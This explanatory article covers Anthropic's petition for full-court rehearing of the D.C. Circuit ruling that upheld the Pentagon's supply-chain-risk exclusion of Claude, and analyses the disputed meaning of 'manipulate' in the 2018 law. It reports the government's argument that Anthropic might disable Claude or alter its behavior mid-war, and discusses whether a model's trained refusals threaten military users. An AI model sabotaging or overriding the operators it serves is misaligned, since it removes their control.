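# Anthropic's petition for a full-court rehearing of its Pentagon case

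## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, to September 2026

On 13 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to rehear its challenge to the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a "supply chain risk". A three-judge panel of the court had upheld that decision 2–1 on 25 September, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

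The case is before the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic's opponents are the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and its Secretary, Pete Hegseth. Both sides agree that the Department may buy its AI from whomever it likes, which Anthropic concedes at the start of its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). They disagree about whether the Department could also use a 2018 law on security risks in technology supply chains to shut Anthropic out of the Department's contracts and those of its contractors.

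### Claude and Claude Gov

Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, which commits it under Delaware law to producing some public benefit as well as a profit. Its large language models, called Claude, learn patterns in language from enormous bodies of text and answer requests in prose or computer code. With access to tools, Claude can also act as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with little supervision. Its military use is contentious because of this ability. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the case Anthropic now wants reheard, Judge Gregory Katsas noted that a military could set Claude up to identify a target, judge that the conditions for attack are met, and launch the weapon by itself.

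US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a line of models that Anthropic built for national-security customers and trained to handle classified material, which ordinary Claude may refuse to work with. The Department used these models through other companies' platforms. One of these companies is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System the US military used in its Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Until shortly before that March 2026 report, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Because so much of the work went through other companies, a ban on Anthropic as a subcontractor mattered as much as the loss of its own contracts.

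The government had vetted Anthropic at length. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's parallel lawsuit, sets out the history. The Department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In June 2025 Claude received the highest level of federal cloud authorization for unclassified work. In July the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement to bring AI into the Department's work, worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

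### The two usage restrictions

Anthropic supplies Claude to every customer under a usage policy that lists prohibited uses. The Department's version was looser than the commercial one, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Both restrictions were already in the contract terms when the Department granted the Top Secret clearance, and Anthropic says the Department did not object to them at the time.

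These restrictions are promises in a contract. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Department uses the model. Anthropic also trains some limits into Claude itself. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave those limits great weight, but they are separate from the two contract terms that started the dispute.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a powerful AI system can automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, for a whole population.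 He objected to autonomous weapons on the more practical ground that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that a failure would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He acknowledged that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and said that the Department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

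A promise to obey the law could not settle the dispute, because Anthropic objected that some surveillance it considers dangerous is legal. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow that surveillance.

### The Department's case for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring commercial AI models to the Department's three million civilian and military personnel. In September, by Anthropic's account, the Department told it to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

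Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). Most of it is about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth told officials to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended. He also wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave its acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memorandum does not mention Anthropic, but its rule applied to every AI supplier, and Anthropic could not comply while it kept its two restrictions.

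The Department's underlying argument is that elected and appointed officials answer for military operations, so a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product may serve has taken some of their authority. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the same point in April, saying that operational control belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only amicus brief (a brief from a non-party) supporting the government. In its summary, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that a supplier that can cut off critical technology, change it or attach terms to its use may endanger operations without intending any sabotage. This matters to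 the lawsuit because it turns an objection to a contract term into a claim about security.

Anthropic denies that it wanted a veto and says it never asked for a role in approving operations. Amodei told the Department that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed one. But Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who led the negotiations for the Department, said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Under a fixed ban, the military knows in advance what it cannot do with a product, whereas a call for an exception would leave the decision with the company in the middle of an operation.

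### From the ultimatum to the exclusion

Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language through the winter, and by January newspapers were reporting the disagreement. On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. The California court relied on an account of the meeting by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, which the government did not dispute. In her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Department, its partners or any other agency. Hegseth also said the Department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defense requires, to obtain Claude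 without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused the request on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to it. He acknowledged that the Department could choose its contractors, and promised to help move the work to another provider if it dropped Claude. He also called the two threats contradictory, because the Department would be labelling Anthropic a security risk under one and Claude essential to national security under the other.

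At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department and some others to phase it out. In a post on X at 5:14 p.m., Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

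The next week, on 3 March, Hegseth signed a formal determination that Anthropic's products presented a supply chain risk, supported by a four-page memorandum by Michael. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The exclusion covered all of the company's products and services and took effect immediately. It was narrower than Hegseth's post in one respect, since contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Department but could still use it for other clients. Amodei stressed this limit to customers on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and announced that Anthropic would go to court.

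Talks had continued in the meantime. Michael sent Amodei new contract language on the morning of 4 March and did not announce that there was no active negotiation until late on 5 March. The Department's Chief Information Officer then ordered every part of the Department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Anthropic dates the order to 6 March, but the California court dates it to 5 March. The Department also cancelled the $200 million agreement.

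### Two designations, two lawsuits

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March because Hegseth had acted under two laws. The first, Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency bar a supplier of information technology from the agency's contracts and subcontracts ("covered procurement actions"). The second, Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), dates from 2010. Only the Department can use it, and it covers only sensitive national-security systems, such as those for intelligence work or the command of forces. Both laws use the term "supply chain risk", but Section 3252 defines it more narrowly.

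Challenges under the two laws go to different courts. A company that wants to contest a federal agency's decision usually sues in a district court, where a single judge rules first and the loser may appeal. Anthropic did this in the Northern District of California, where it challenged the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. For Section 4713, 41 U.S.C. § 1327 requires the supplier to file directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days and bars every other court from hearing the dispute. Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) says in a footnote that the D.C. Circuit had no power to review the Section 3252 designation directly. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, five days after the letters arrived, and Hickey (2026) reported the filings the same day in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

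A petition for review asks an appeals court to examine an agency's decision and strike it down if it is unlawful. There is no trial, so the judges read the agency's record and the parties' briefs, then question the lawyers. Under Section 1327, the D.C. Circuit must set an exclusion aside if the agency exceeded its legal powers, acted arbitrarily, lacked substantial support in its record, skipped required procedures or violated the Constitution. Anthropic alleged all five in its petition. No district judge had ruled on the Section 4713 exclusion, so the three-judge panel was the first to decide whether it was lawful.

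The two cases have gone in opposite directions. The California court blocked the measures before it with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims. That judgment does not cover the Section 4713 exclusion, and a victory in Washington would not undo the Section 3252 designation, so Anthropic has to win both cases to be entirely free of the label. It told the D.C. Circuit that success there would be a first step toward full relief.

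### The case in the D.C. Circuit

The petition of 9 March became case No. 26-1049. On 8 April the panel declined to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending, but it set a fast schedule. In its *Order* (2026), the D.C. Circuit called the questions "novel and difficult" and wrote that it had found no precedent that shed much light on them. It told both sides to explain, among other things, whether Anthropic can affect how its models work before or after it delivers them to the Department.

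Fifteen amicus briefs supported Anthropic, including ones from former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of the rival AI developers OpenAI and Google. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government.

Judges Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson heard argument on 19 May, with 15 minutes for each side. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Two days later the panel ordered another round of briefs.

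The Department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, while the judges were considering the case. Anthropic then filed a second petition, No. 26-1162, which Foretek (2026) described as "protective" in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. Lawyers file a protective petition to avoid losing on a technicality, here the possibility that the June decision had replaced the one under challenge. The panel joined the two petitions on 24 June and took more briefs over the summer, the last on 3 August, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

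On 25 September 2026 Katsas and Rao, over Henderson's dissent, denied both petitions and left the Section 4713 exclusion in force.

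## What a full-court rehearing is, and what the petition asks for

Federal appeals courts decide most cases in panels of three judges. Later panels must follow a panel's published opinions, and ordinarily only the full court or the Supreme Court can overrule them. A party that loses before a panel may ask the same three judges to reconsider, ask the full court to rehear the case, or ask the Supreme Court to take it.

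Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by either the panel or the full court. It made both requests in a single "petition for panel rehearing or rehearing en banc" in Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026).

### Panel rehearing, rehearing en banc and Supreme Court review

Panel rehearing lets the three judges who decided a case correct oversights if they choose to. Under the current Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 40, in effect since 1 December 2024 (Supreme Court of the United States, 2024), the losing party must identify each point of law or fact that it believes the court "overlooked or misapprehended". To win this way, Anthropic would have to persuade Katsas or Rao to leave the majority and side with Henderson. The court grants very few such petitions, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Handbook of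 Practice and Internal Procedures* (2025). But a panel can also correct or narrow its opinion without changing who wins. If the panel amended its decision, Anthropic would have a new period in which to request a full-court rehearing.

Rehearing en banc is a new hearing before all the court's active judges. They can reject the panel's reasoning and can also overrule the court's older decisions, which a panel normally cannot do. Under Rule 40, panel rehearing is the "ordinary means of reconsidering a panel decision", while rehearing en banc "is not favored".

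To reach the Supreme Court, a party files a petition for a writ of certiorari, which the justices may refuse. Anthropic can still do this after asking the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing. A party generally has 90 days to petition the Supreme Court, counted from the appeals court's judgment or from its denial of a timely rehearing petition, whichever is later. Without the October filing, Anthropic's time would have run out on 24 December 2026. If the D.C. Circuit refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic will have 90 days from the refusal.

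### From filing to vote

When the United States, one of its agencies or one of its officers is a party, both sides have 45 days after judgment to petition for rehearing, so Anthropic had until 9 November. In other cases the usual federal deadline is 14 days, which the D.C. Circuit extends to 30. Anthropic filed on 13 October, the 18th day, as Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026) reported. It had a reason to file early, because the exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

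A petition is limited to 3,900 words, even if it asks for both kinds of rehearing. Anthropic's main brief to the panel was 12,890 words, according to the D.C. Circuit docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The company could not reargue its whole case in less than a third of the space, so it had to choose the points most likely to interest judges who had not heard it.

The government may not answer the petition unless the court asks it to. The court ordinarily asks for a response before it grants a petition, so an order for one would be the first public sign that the court might rehear the case. It would be a weak sign, because the clerk issues the order if even one judge wants a response. The response would have the same word limit as the petition, and the lawyers may not argue orally about whether to rehear the case.

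The D.C. Circuit (2024) also amended its rules so that outsiders can file amicus briefs on a petition for rehearing en banc only by invitation. The order bars any brief that would force a member of the full court to step aside. These limits apply to the supporters who came forward a week after Anthropic filed. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA Director Leon Panetta, former national-security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case. Some of them had supported Anthropic before the panel, where the court accepts amicus briefs more freely.

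The D.C. Circuit's Handbook describes two stages for considering the petition. First, the clerk sends the petition and an electronic vote sheet to the panel's members and all the other active judges, any of whom may call for a vote on rehearing en banc. The full court votes only if one of them does. If no judge calls for a vote or asks for more time within a set period, the clerk denies the petition. Henderson could call for a vote herself, so the call need not come from a judge outside the panel.

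If a judge calls for a vote, the clerk sends a new vote sheet to the full court. Only active judges may vote on whether to rehear the case, though a senior judge (one who has moved to a lighter caseload) may call for a vote after sitting on the panel. Rehearing requires a majority of all the active judges who have not recused themselves, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The court had eleven active judges when it amended its rules in December 2024. With that number and no recusals, Anthropic would need six votes.

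Rule 40 sets no deadline for the court to decide. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) still treated the petition as undecided on 20 November, and no ruling had come to light by early December. As of 20 November, there was no public report that the court had asked for a response or that the government had filed one. The Department has not publicly stated its view of the petition. Bot Mutiny noted that a Pentagon spokesperson told CNBC the agency does not comment on pending litigation.

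The wait could mean that a judge has asked for a vote or for more time. But it is hard to infer much from it, because the court does not publish the deadline for its judges to call for a vote.

### What a grant would change

If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will vacate (cancel) the panel's judgment, which denied Anthropic's two petitions for review. Those petitions would again be undecided, as they were before 25 September. The court may vacate only part of the judgment, so it could rehear one question, such as whether Anthropic should have had notice, and leave the panel's other rulings in place.

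Under the D.C. Circuit's Rule 40, vacating the panel's judgment does not ordinarily vacate its opinion, which contains the panel's reasons. But the court sometimes vacates both, as it did on 17 December 2025 in a dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the law firm Orrick reported in *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction* (2025). The same order kept a district court's injunction against the Bureau in effect, subject to a partial stay, and set oral argument for 24 February 2026.

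Anthropic has no comparable injunction for the full court to preserve, because the panel refused in April to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion. Granting the petition would therefore not by itself let the Department's contractors use Claude again in their work for the Department. Anthropic would need either a separate order suspending the exclusion or a final victory.

The full court may decide a case on the briefs already filed with the panel or ask for new ones. It almost always hears oral argument. All the active judges sit, joined by any senior judge from the original panel who wants to take part. They then issue a new judgment, which could uphold the exclusion again. If a recusal left an even number of judges and they split equally, the court would affirm the decision under review. Here that is the Department's decision, so Anthropic would remain excluded.

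### Why an error is not enough

A petition for rehearing en banc has to begin by stating at least one of four grounds, and the court will ordinarily refuse a rehearing if none of them applies:

- The panel's decision conflicts with another decision of the same court, so that the full court must act to keep its decisions uniform.
- The panel's decision conflicts with a decision of the Supreme Court.
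- The panel's decision conflicts with an authoritative decision of another federal appeals court.
- The case involves one or more questions of exceptional importance.

A mistake by the panel is not one of the listed grounds for rehearing, so a judge may think that the panel misread a law or misjudged the evidence and still vote against rehearing. Part of the reason is that a rehearing takes up the whole court's time on a case that three of its judges have already heard. The other judges have also had an earlier chance to notice problems, because the D.C. Circuit sends all of them the final draft of every published opinion. Any active judge may propose a full-court rehearing, even if no party asks for one.

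Anthropic argues that the case is exceptionally important and that the panel's ruling conflicts with decisions of the Supreme Court and of the D.C. Circuit itself, according to Bot Mutiny. It also points to a conflict with the August ruling in California. That conflict doesn't directly fit any of the three conflict grounds for rehearing, because the California ruling came from a district court and the rule on conflicts between courts covers only appeals courts.

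Cases under Section 4713 can go only to the D.C. Circuit, so a conflict with another appeals court is practically impossible. On most federal statutes, a second appeals court may disagree with the first, which gives the Supreme Court a reason to step in. The absence of that possibility here strengthens Anthropic's claim to the full court's attention, because a mistaken reading of Section 4713 would bind every future supplier that challenges an exclusion.

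In April the panel called the questions "novel and difficult" and said there was little precedent to go on. That is good evidence that the case is exceptionally important, but it weakens Anthropic's claim that the panel's decision conflicts with earlier ones. If no earlier decision addressed the meaning of Section 4713, the panel's reading of it can hardly conflict with one. The claims of conflict are more promising on the constitutional questions, where courts have many earlier decisions to compare.

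Rule 40 does not define "exceptional importance", so the judges have wide discretion in applying it. Anthropic tries to meet the standard by arguing that the decision threatens other businesses too. The company warns that US companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands if the decision stands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A skeptical judge could answer that the panel ruled on an unusual product, an AI model whose supplier trains some limits into it, and that few other contractors sell anything similar. The decision's reach depends on how the majority read the statute.

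### The petition's four arguments

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic first argues that the majority's reading gives the Secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, because they can exclude a supplier without any evidence that it is hostile or has a bad motive. Of the four arguments, this is the broadest claim about other companies and the closest match to the exceptional importance ground for rehearing.

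Anthropic's next argument is about the 2018 law's procedure, which requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, with an exception for urgent national-security needs. Anthropic says that Hegseth invoked the exception in "a single conclusory sentence", and that the majority was wrong to treat the missing steps as harmless error, a legal mistake that does not undo a decision because it did not harm the party complaining of it.

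Anthropic also claims that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled it to notice, whatever the statute allowed. It argues that D.C. Circuit precedent requires notice and a chance to respond before a national-security designation, unless the government shows a particular need to withhold them. The company complains that it received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". This argument alleges a conflict with the D.C. Circuit's own decisions, which the full court has the clearest responsibility for keeping consistent.

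Finally, Anthropic argues that the exclusion punished it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The majority found no evidence of a retaliatory motive. In response, Anthropic cites Hegseth's public attacks on its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "defective altruism", and the California court's finding of direct evidence that the company's speech motivated the parallel designation.

Anthropic also disputes the Department's account of the facts, but in Bot Mutiny's summary this is part of the petition's background, not a separate argument. The company says it first saw the Department's reasons on 19 March, when the government disclosed the Michael memorandum, more than two weeks after the exclusion took effect. It also says the Department later changed its explanation of the risk. A factual dispute in one case would rarely interest a full court by itself, but this one can still matter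 because whether the Department had enough evidence depends partly on what the law counts as a supply chain risk.

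## What counts as a "supply chain risk" under the 2018 law

The panel divided over the 2018 law's definition of "supply chain risk" in 41 U.S.C. § 4713(k)(6), and mostly over the verb "manipulate." Katsas and Rao took it to mean ordinary control over how a product works, while Henderson took it to mean subversion. According to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, no court had interpreted the statute when Hegseth announced the designation, and there was no known case of the government designating an American company.

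### The definition, part by part

The D.C. Circuit set out the whole definition in its opinion. It has four parts:

- Who might act: "any person".
- What that person might do: "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate".
- What the act might affect: the "design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation, maintenance, disposition, or retirement" of an information-technology product.
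- To what end: to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or is used, or the information on it.

The person who might tamper with a product does not have to be its supplier. If a foreign intelligence service could slip code into an honest company's updates, that company's product would carry a supply chain risk. An agency also does not have to show that anyone has already tampered with the product, because the definition covers what a person "may" do. The definition covers nearly the whole life of a product, so a choice a developer makes while training a model can matter as much as an intrusion after delivery.

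An agency can exclude anyone under Section 4713 only if there is a risk that meets the definition and the agency head finds the exclusion necessary.

### How the majority read it

The majority's conclusion follows from three premises about words and one about Claude.

The 2018 law's definition covers "any person", with no exception for friendly companies. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Anthropic told the court in March that Congress was guarding against hostile states "and other bad actors", and that the definition should not cover an American company without ties to foreign adversaries. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic as an amicus. In its main brief, Anthropic restated the definition as the risk that "hostile actors" will tamper with a product, but Congress wrote "any person". The older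 Section 3252 covers only an "adversary", which suggests that Congress chose the wider phrase in 2018 on purpose.

The majority's definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" don't include a motive. To manipulate a product means only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny a function means "to decline to grant or allow" it.

Anthropic acknowledges that it trains limits into its models. The majority reasons that Anthropic therefore controls Claude's design and operation to disallow certain uses. On this reading, Anthropic is manipulating a product to deny its function, which meets the law's definition of a "supply chain risk."

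Katsas wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The argument works if the majority read the definition correctly, and that reading let the exclusion stand without any finding that Anthropic was disloyal or hostile. The Department had also offered a harsher theory. The Michael memorandum called the company a "hostile party", as Bot Mutiny reported. In a March filing, the government's lawyers warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Wartime sabotage would fit almost any reading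 of the definition, but the government would have to show a real risk of it.

### Henderson's reply: judging a word by its neighbors

Dictionaries support both sides' readings of "manipulate", so only context can show which one applies here. A pilot manipulates the controls of an aircraft, and a swindler manipulates an investor. Anthropic's brief cited the *Oxford English Dictionary* for the second sense, to control or influence "in a subtle, devious, or underhand manner".

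Henderson found that context in the neighboring verbs. Under the canon (a rule of thumb for reading legal texts) called *noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its associates"), a word with several meanings takes the one that fits the words around it. A related canon, *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), limits general phrases at the end of a list, such as "or otherwise manipulate", to things like the items before them.

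Chief Justice John Roberts gave an example in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). A zoo puts up a sign telling visitors not to pet, feed, yell at or throw objects at the animals, "or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who chats with a friend near the gorilla may well disturb it, but has not broken the rule, because everything else on the sign involves harassing the animals directly.

By the same reasoning, Henderson limited "manipulate" to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", because "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe hostile acts. She concluded that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. At oral argument in May, she had said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg. If the law requires malice or deception,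 that view of the evidence is enough to decide the case.

According to CCIA, the majority concluded that the same verbs require neither a bad motive nor secrecy. The wording gives this reading some support. "Extract data" can describe something innocent, such as an ordinary program sending crash reports to its maker. And "maliciously" modifies only one of the verbs, so a reader could infer that Congress required malice only for that verb.

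But the broad reading makes much of the list redundant. If "manipulate" just means control, it already covers sabotage and planting malicious code, since both involve controlling a product's design or operation, and Congress had no need to mention either. The definition also becomes nearly circular, because "manipulate" appears in it twice. It would describe a person who controls a product's design so as to control its function, which every engineer does. Henderson similarly objected that, under the Secretary's "sterilized definition", a contractor able to enforce its restrictions presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

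The government's own lawyer, Eric Hamilton, used "manipulate" in something close to Henderson's sense when he contrasted it with open objection. He told a court the worry was that Anthropic, "instead of merely raising concerns and pushing back", would "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A remark at a hearing does not settle what a statute means, but this one shows how naturally the word suggests something underhand.

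*Fischer* may help Anthropic in another way, though it is not decisive. It concerned a criminal law against destroying or altering evidence, with a catch-all for anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. Prosecutors had used the catch-all against people who entered the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A D.C. Circuit panel accepted that broad reading in 2023, over a dissent by Katsas, and the Supreme Court then adopted a narrower reading much like his. Anthropic can fairly ask why a list should narrow the word "otherwise" in that law but not in this one. The majority's best answer is probably that the list in *Fischer* was plainly about evidence, while what the verbs in Section 4713 share could be a hostile motive or only an unwelcome effect.

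### What Congress was worried about

Henderson also relied on the law's history. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. Frazier accepts that hearings, committee reports and floor statements cannot decide a case by themselves. After Justice Elena Kagan quipped, "We're all textualists now", some observers predicted that courts would stop using them. But Frazier notes that justices across the Supreme Court's interpretive spectrum have recently been willing to look beyond the text.

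The most useful document is a 2018 Senate committee report. In passages that Anthropic's brief quotes, the committee worried that hostile states and other bad actors could reach classified information through the government's technology suppliers. One recent example it gave was Kaspersky Lab, a Russian software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, whose products Congress had already banned from federal agencies. The other was Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. The committee wrote that the Chinese government had used their equipment and services "for nefarious purposes".

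The law's context and later use fit the same pattern. Congress passed it as one title of the *SECURE Technology Act*, alongside measures on disclosing security vulnerabilities at the Department of Homeland Security. Before this dispute, as far as Anthropic knows, the government had publicly used the 2018 law only once, against a Swiss company that the Kremlin had praised for paying its "debts to the Motherland". That action did not rely on Section 4713.

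None of these examples resembles a contract dispute with an American supplier, but a law's words can cover more than the problems that prompted it. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998) that laws often cover "reasonably comparable evils" beyond the main one. The committee's phrase "other bad actors" suggests that an open restriction on use is not comparable to espionage, although the phrase doesn't limit the law to foreigners. The history therefore supports Henderson's argument about subversion more than any argument that American companies are exempt.

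Judges who put the text first usually consult a committee report only if they find the text ambiguous, so the legislative history is likely to matter most to a judge who already doubts that "manipulate" has one plain meaning.

### The case for the broad reading

The best argument for the majority is that a unit that loses its software in the middle of an operation suffers the same harm whether the supplier is an enemy or a company with ethical objections. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, made this argument in an amicus brief supporting the government. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, applies it to companies whose technology has become part of national-security operations, arguing that the government may then treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as serious supply-chain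 concerns.

Motive is also hard to prove. If an agency had to show malice before acting, it might have to wait until a supplier had done some of the damage that Section 4713 is meant to prevent. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which backed Anthropic, acknowledged the importance of the power. Its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) says that Congress gave the Department "substantial power to mitigate supply-chain risks".

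This argument is persuasive for hidden or unpredictable limits, but weaker for limits a supplier announces in advance. A buyer who knows about a restriction can refuse it, plan around it or buy elsewhere. Anthropic's brief lists several ordinary tools the Department has for doing so, including ending a contract for the government's convenience, negotiating with a prime contractor to remove a subcontractor, and declining to award new work to a company it does not consider responsible. These tools are of little use against a back door nobody has found, which is a good reason to think Congress created the special power for hidden threats. Anthropic adds that a real saboteur would have accepted the Department's terms and then secretly subverted its systems.

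The distinction between open and hidden limits is less clear than Anthropic suggests. The Department could read the two usage restrictions in the contract, but nobody can list in advance every request that a trained model will refuse. A military buyer could reasonably worry about those refusals even if it trusted the company and had no objection to the contract.

### Four illustrations

The two readings lead to different results in fairly ordinary commercial situations. The four examples below do not come from the court's opinions.

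Suppose a supplier hides a back door in its network software so that it can read the traffic. Both readings cover this because the supplier uses deception to control the product's operation and surveil its use.

A vendor might remotely disable its software when a customer stops paying. On the majority's reading, the vendor controls the product's operation so as to deny its use, and its wish to be paid is irrelevant. On Henderson's reading, it matters whether the vendor disclosed the switch. Enforcing a shut-off clause in the contract would be upfront, but using a concealed switch would look much more like sabotage. The majority's broad reading is most attractive in this case, because a military unit could lose a working system over an unpaid invoice. Henderson would leave the Department to protect itself by refusing the clause.

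On the majority's reading, an AI developer that trains its model to refuse weapons requests is manipulating it so as to deny a function, even if the model refuses every customer alike. Henderson's reading does not cover such training, provided that the developer is open about it. The majority noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, which is a similar restriction. AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so much of the industry would meet the majority's definition. Whether any one company faced exclusion would then depend on the agency's other findings.

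The hardest case for the majority's reading is a vendor whose contract bans some uses of its mapping software but who has no technical control over it. Henderson's reading clearly does not cover this vendor. The majority relied on the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, whereas the mapping software would keep working whatever the customer did with it. A court could therefore hold that the vendor has manipulated nothing. But the definition includes manipulating "distribution". Under the dictionary meanings the majority used, a vendor that sells only on restrictive terms is arguably controlling distribution in order to refuse a use.

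If the government won that argument, Section 4713 would cover restrictive software licenses in general. Henderson described the majority's rule as covering a contractor "willing and able to enforce" its restrictions, so she seems to have thought the rule still required some power to enforce them. But a vendor can also enforce a contract by suing, so her description doesn't settle the matter.

### How much power the ruling gives

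The petition's complaint of "virtually unchecked power" for "the Secretary (and others) over all contractors" rests on how many suppliers the majority's definition covers.

The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* gives the power to "the head of an executive agency", so the ruling matters well beyond the Pentagon. The Pentagon also has a seat on the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which manages supply-chain risk across the government, and Anthropic points out in its brief that a designation by one agency could start a process that ends in exclusion from all of them.

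Section 4713 covers information technology, so it does not apply to every contractor. A supplier of boots or fuel, for example, is outside it. The companies it covers have several protections. An agency head normally needs a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer that identifies a "significant" risk. The supplier normally has 30 days to respond. The agency head must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. After that, the supplier can ask the D.C. Circuit to set the exclusion aside.

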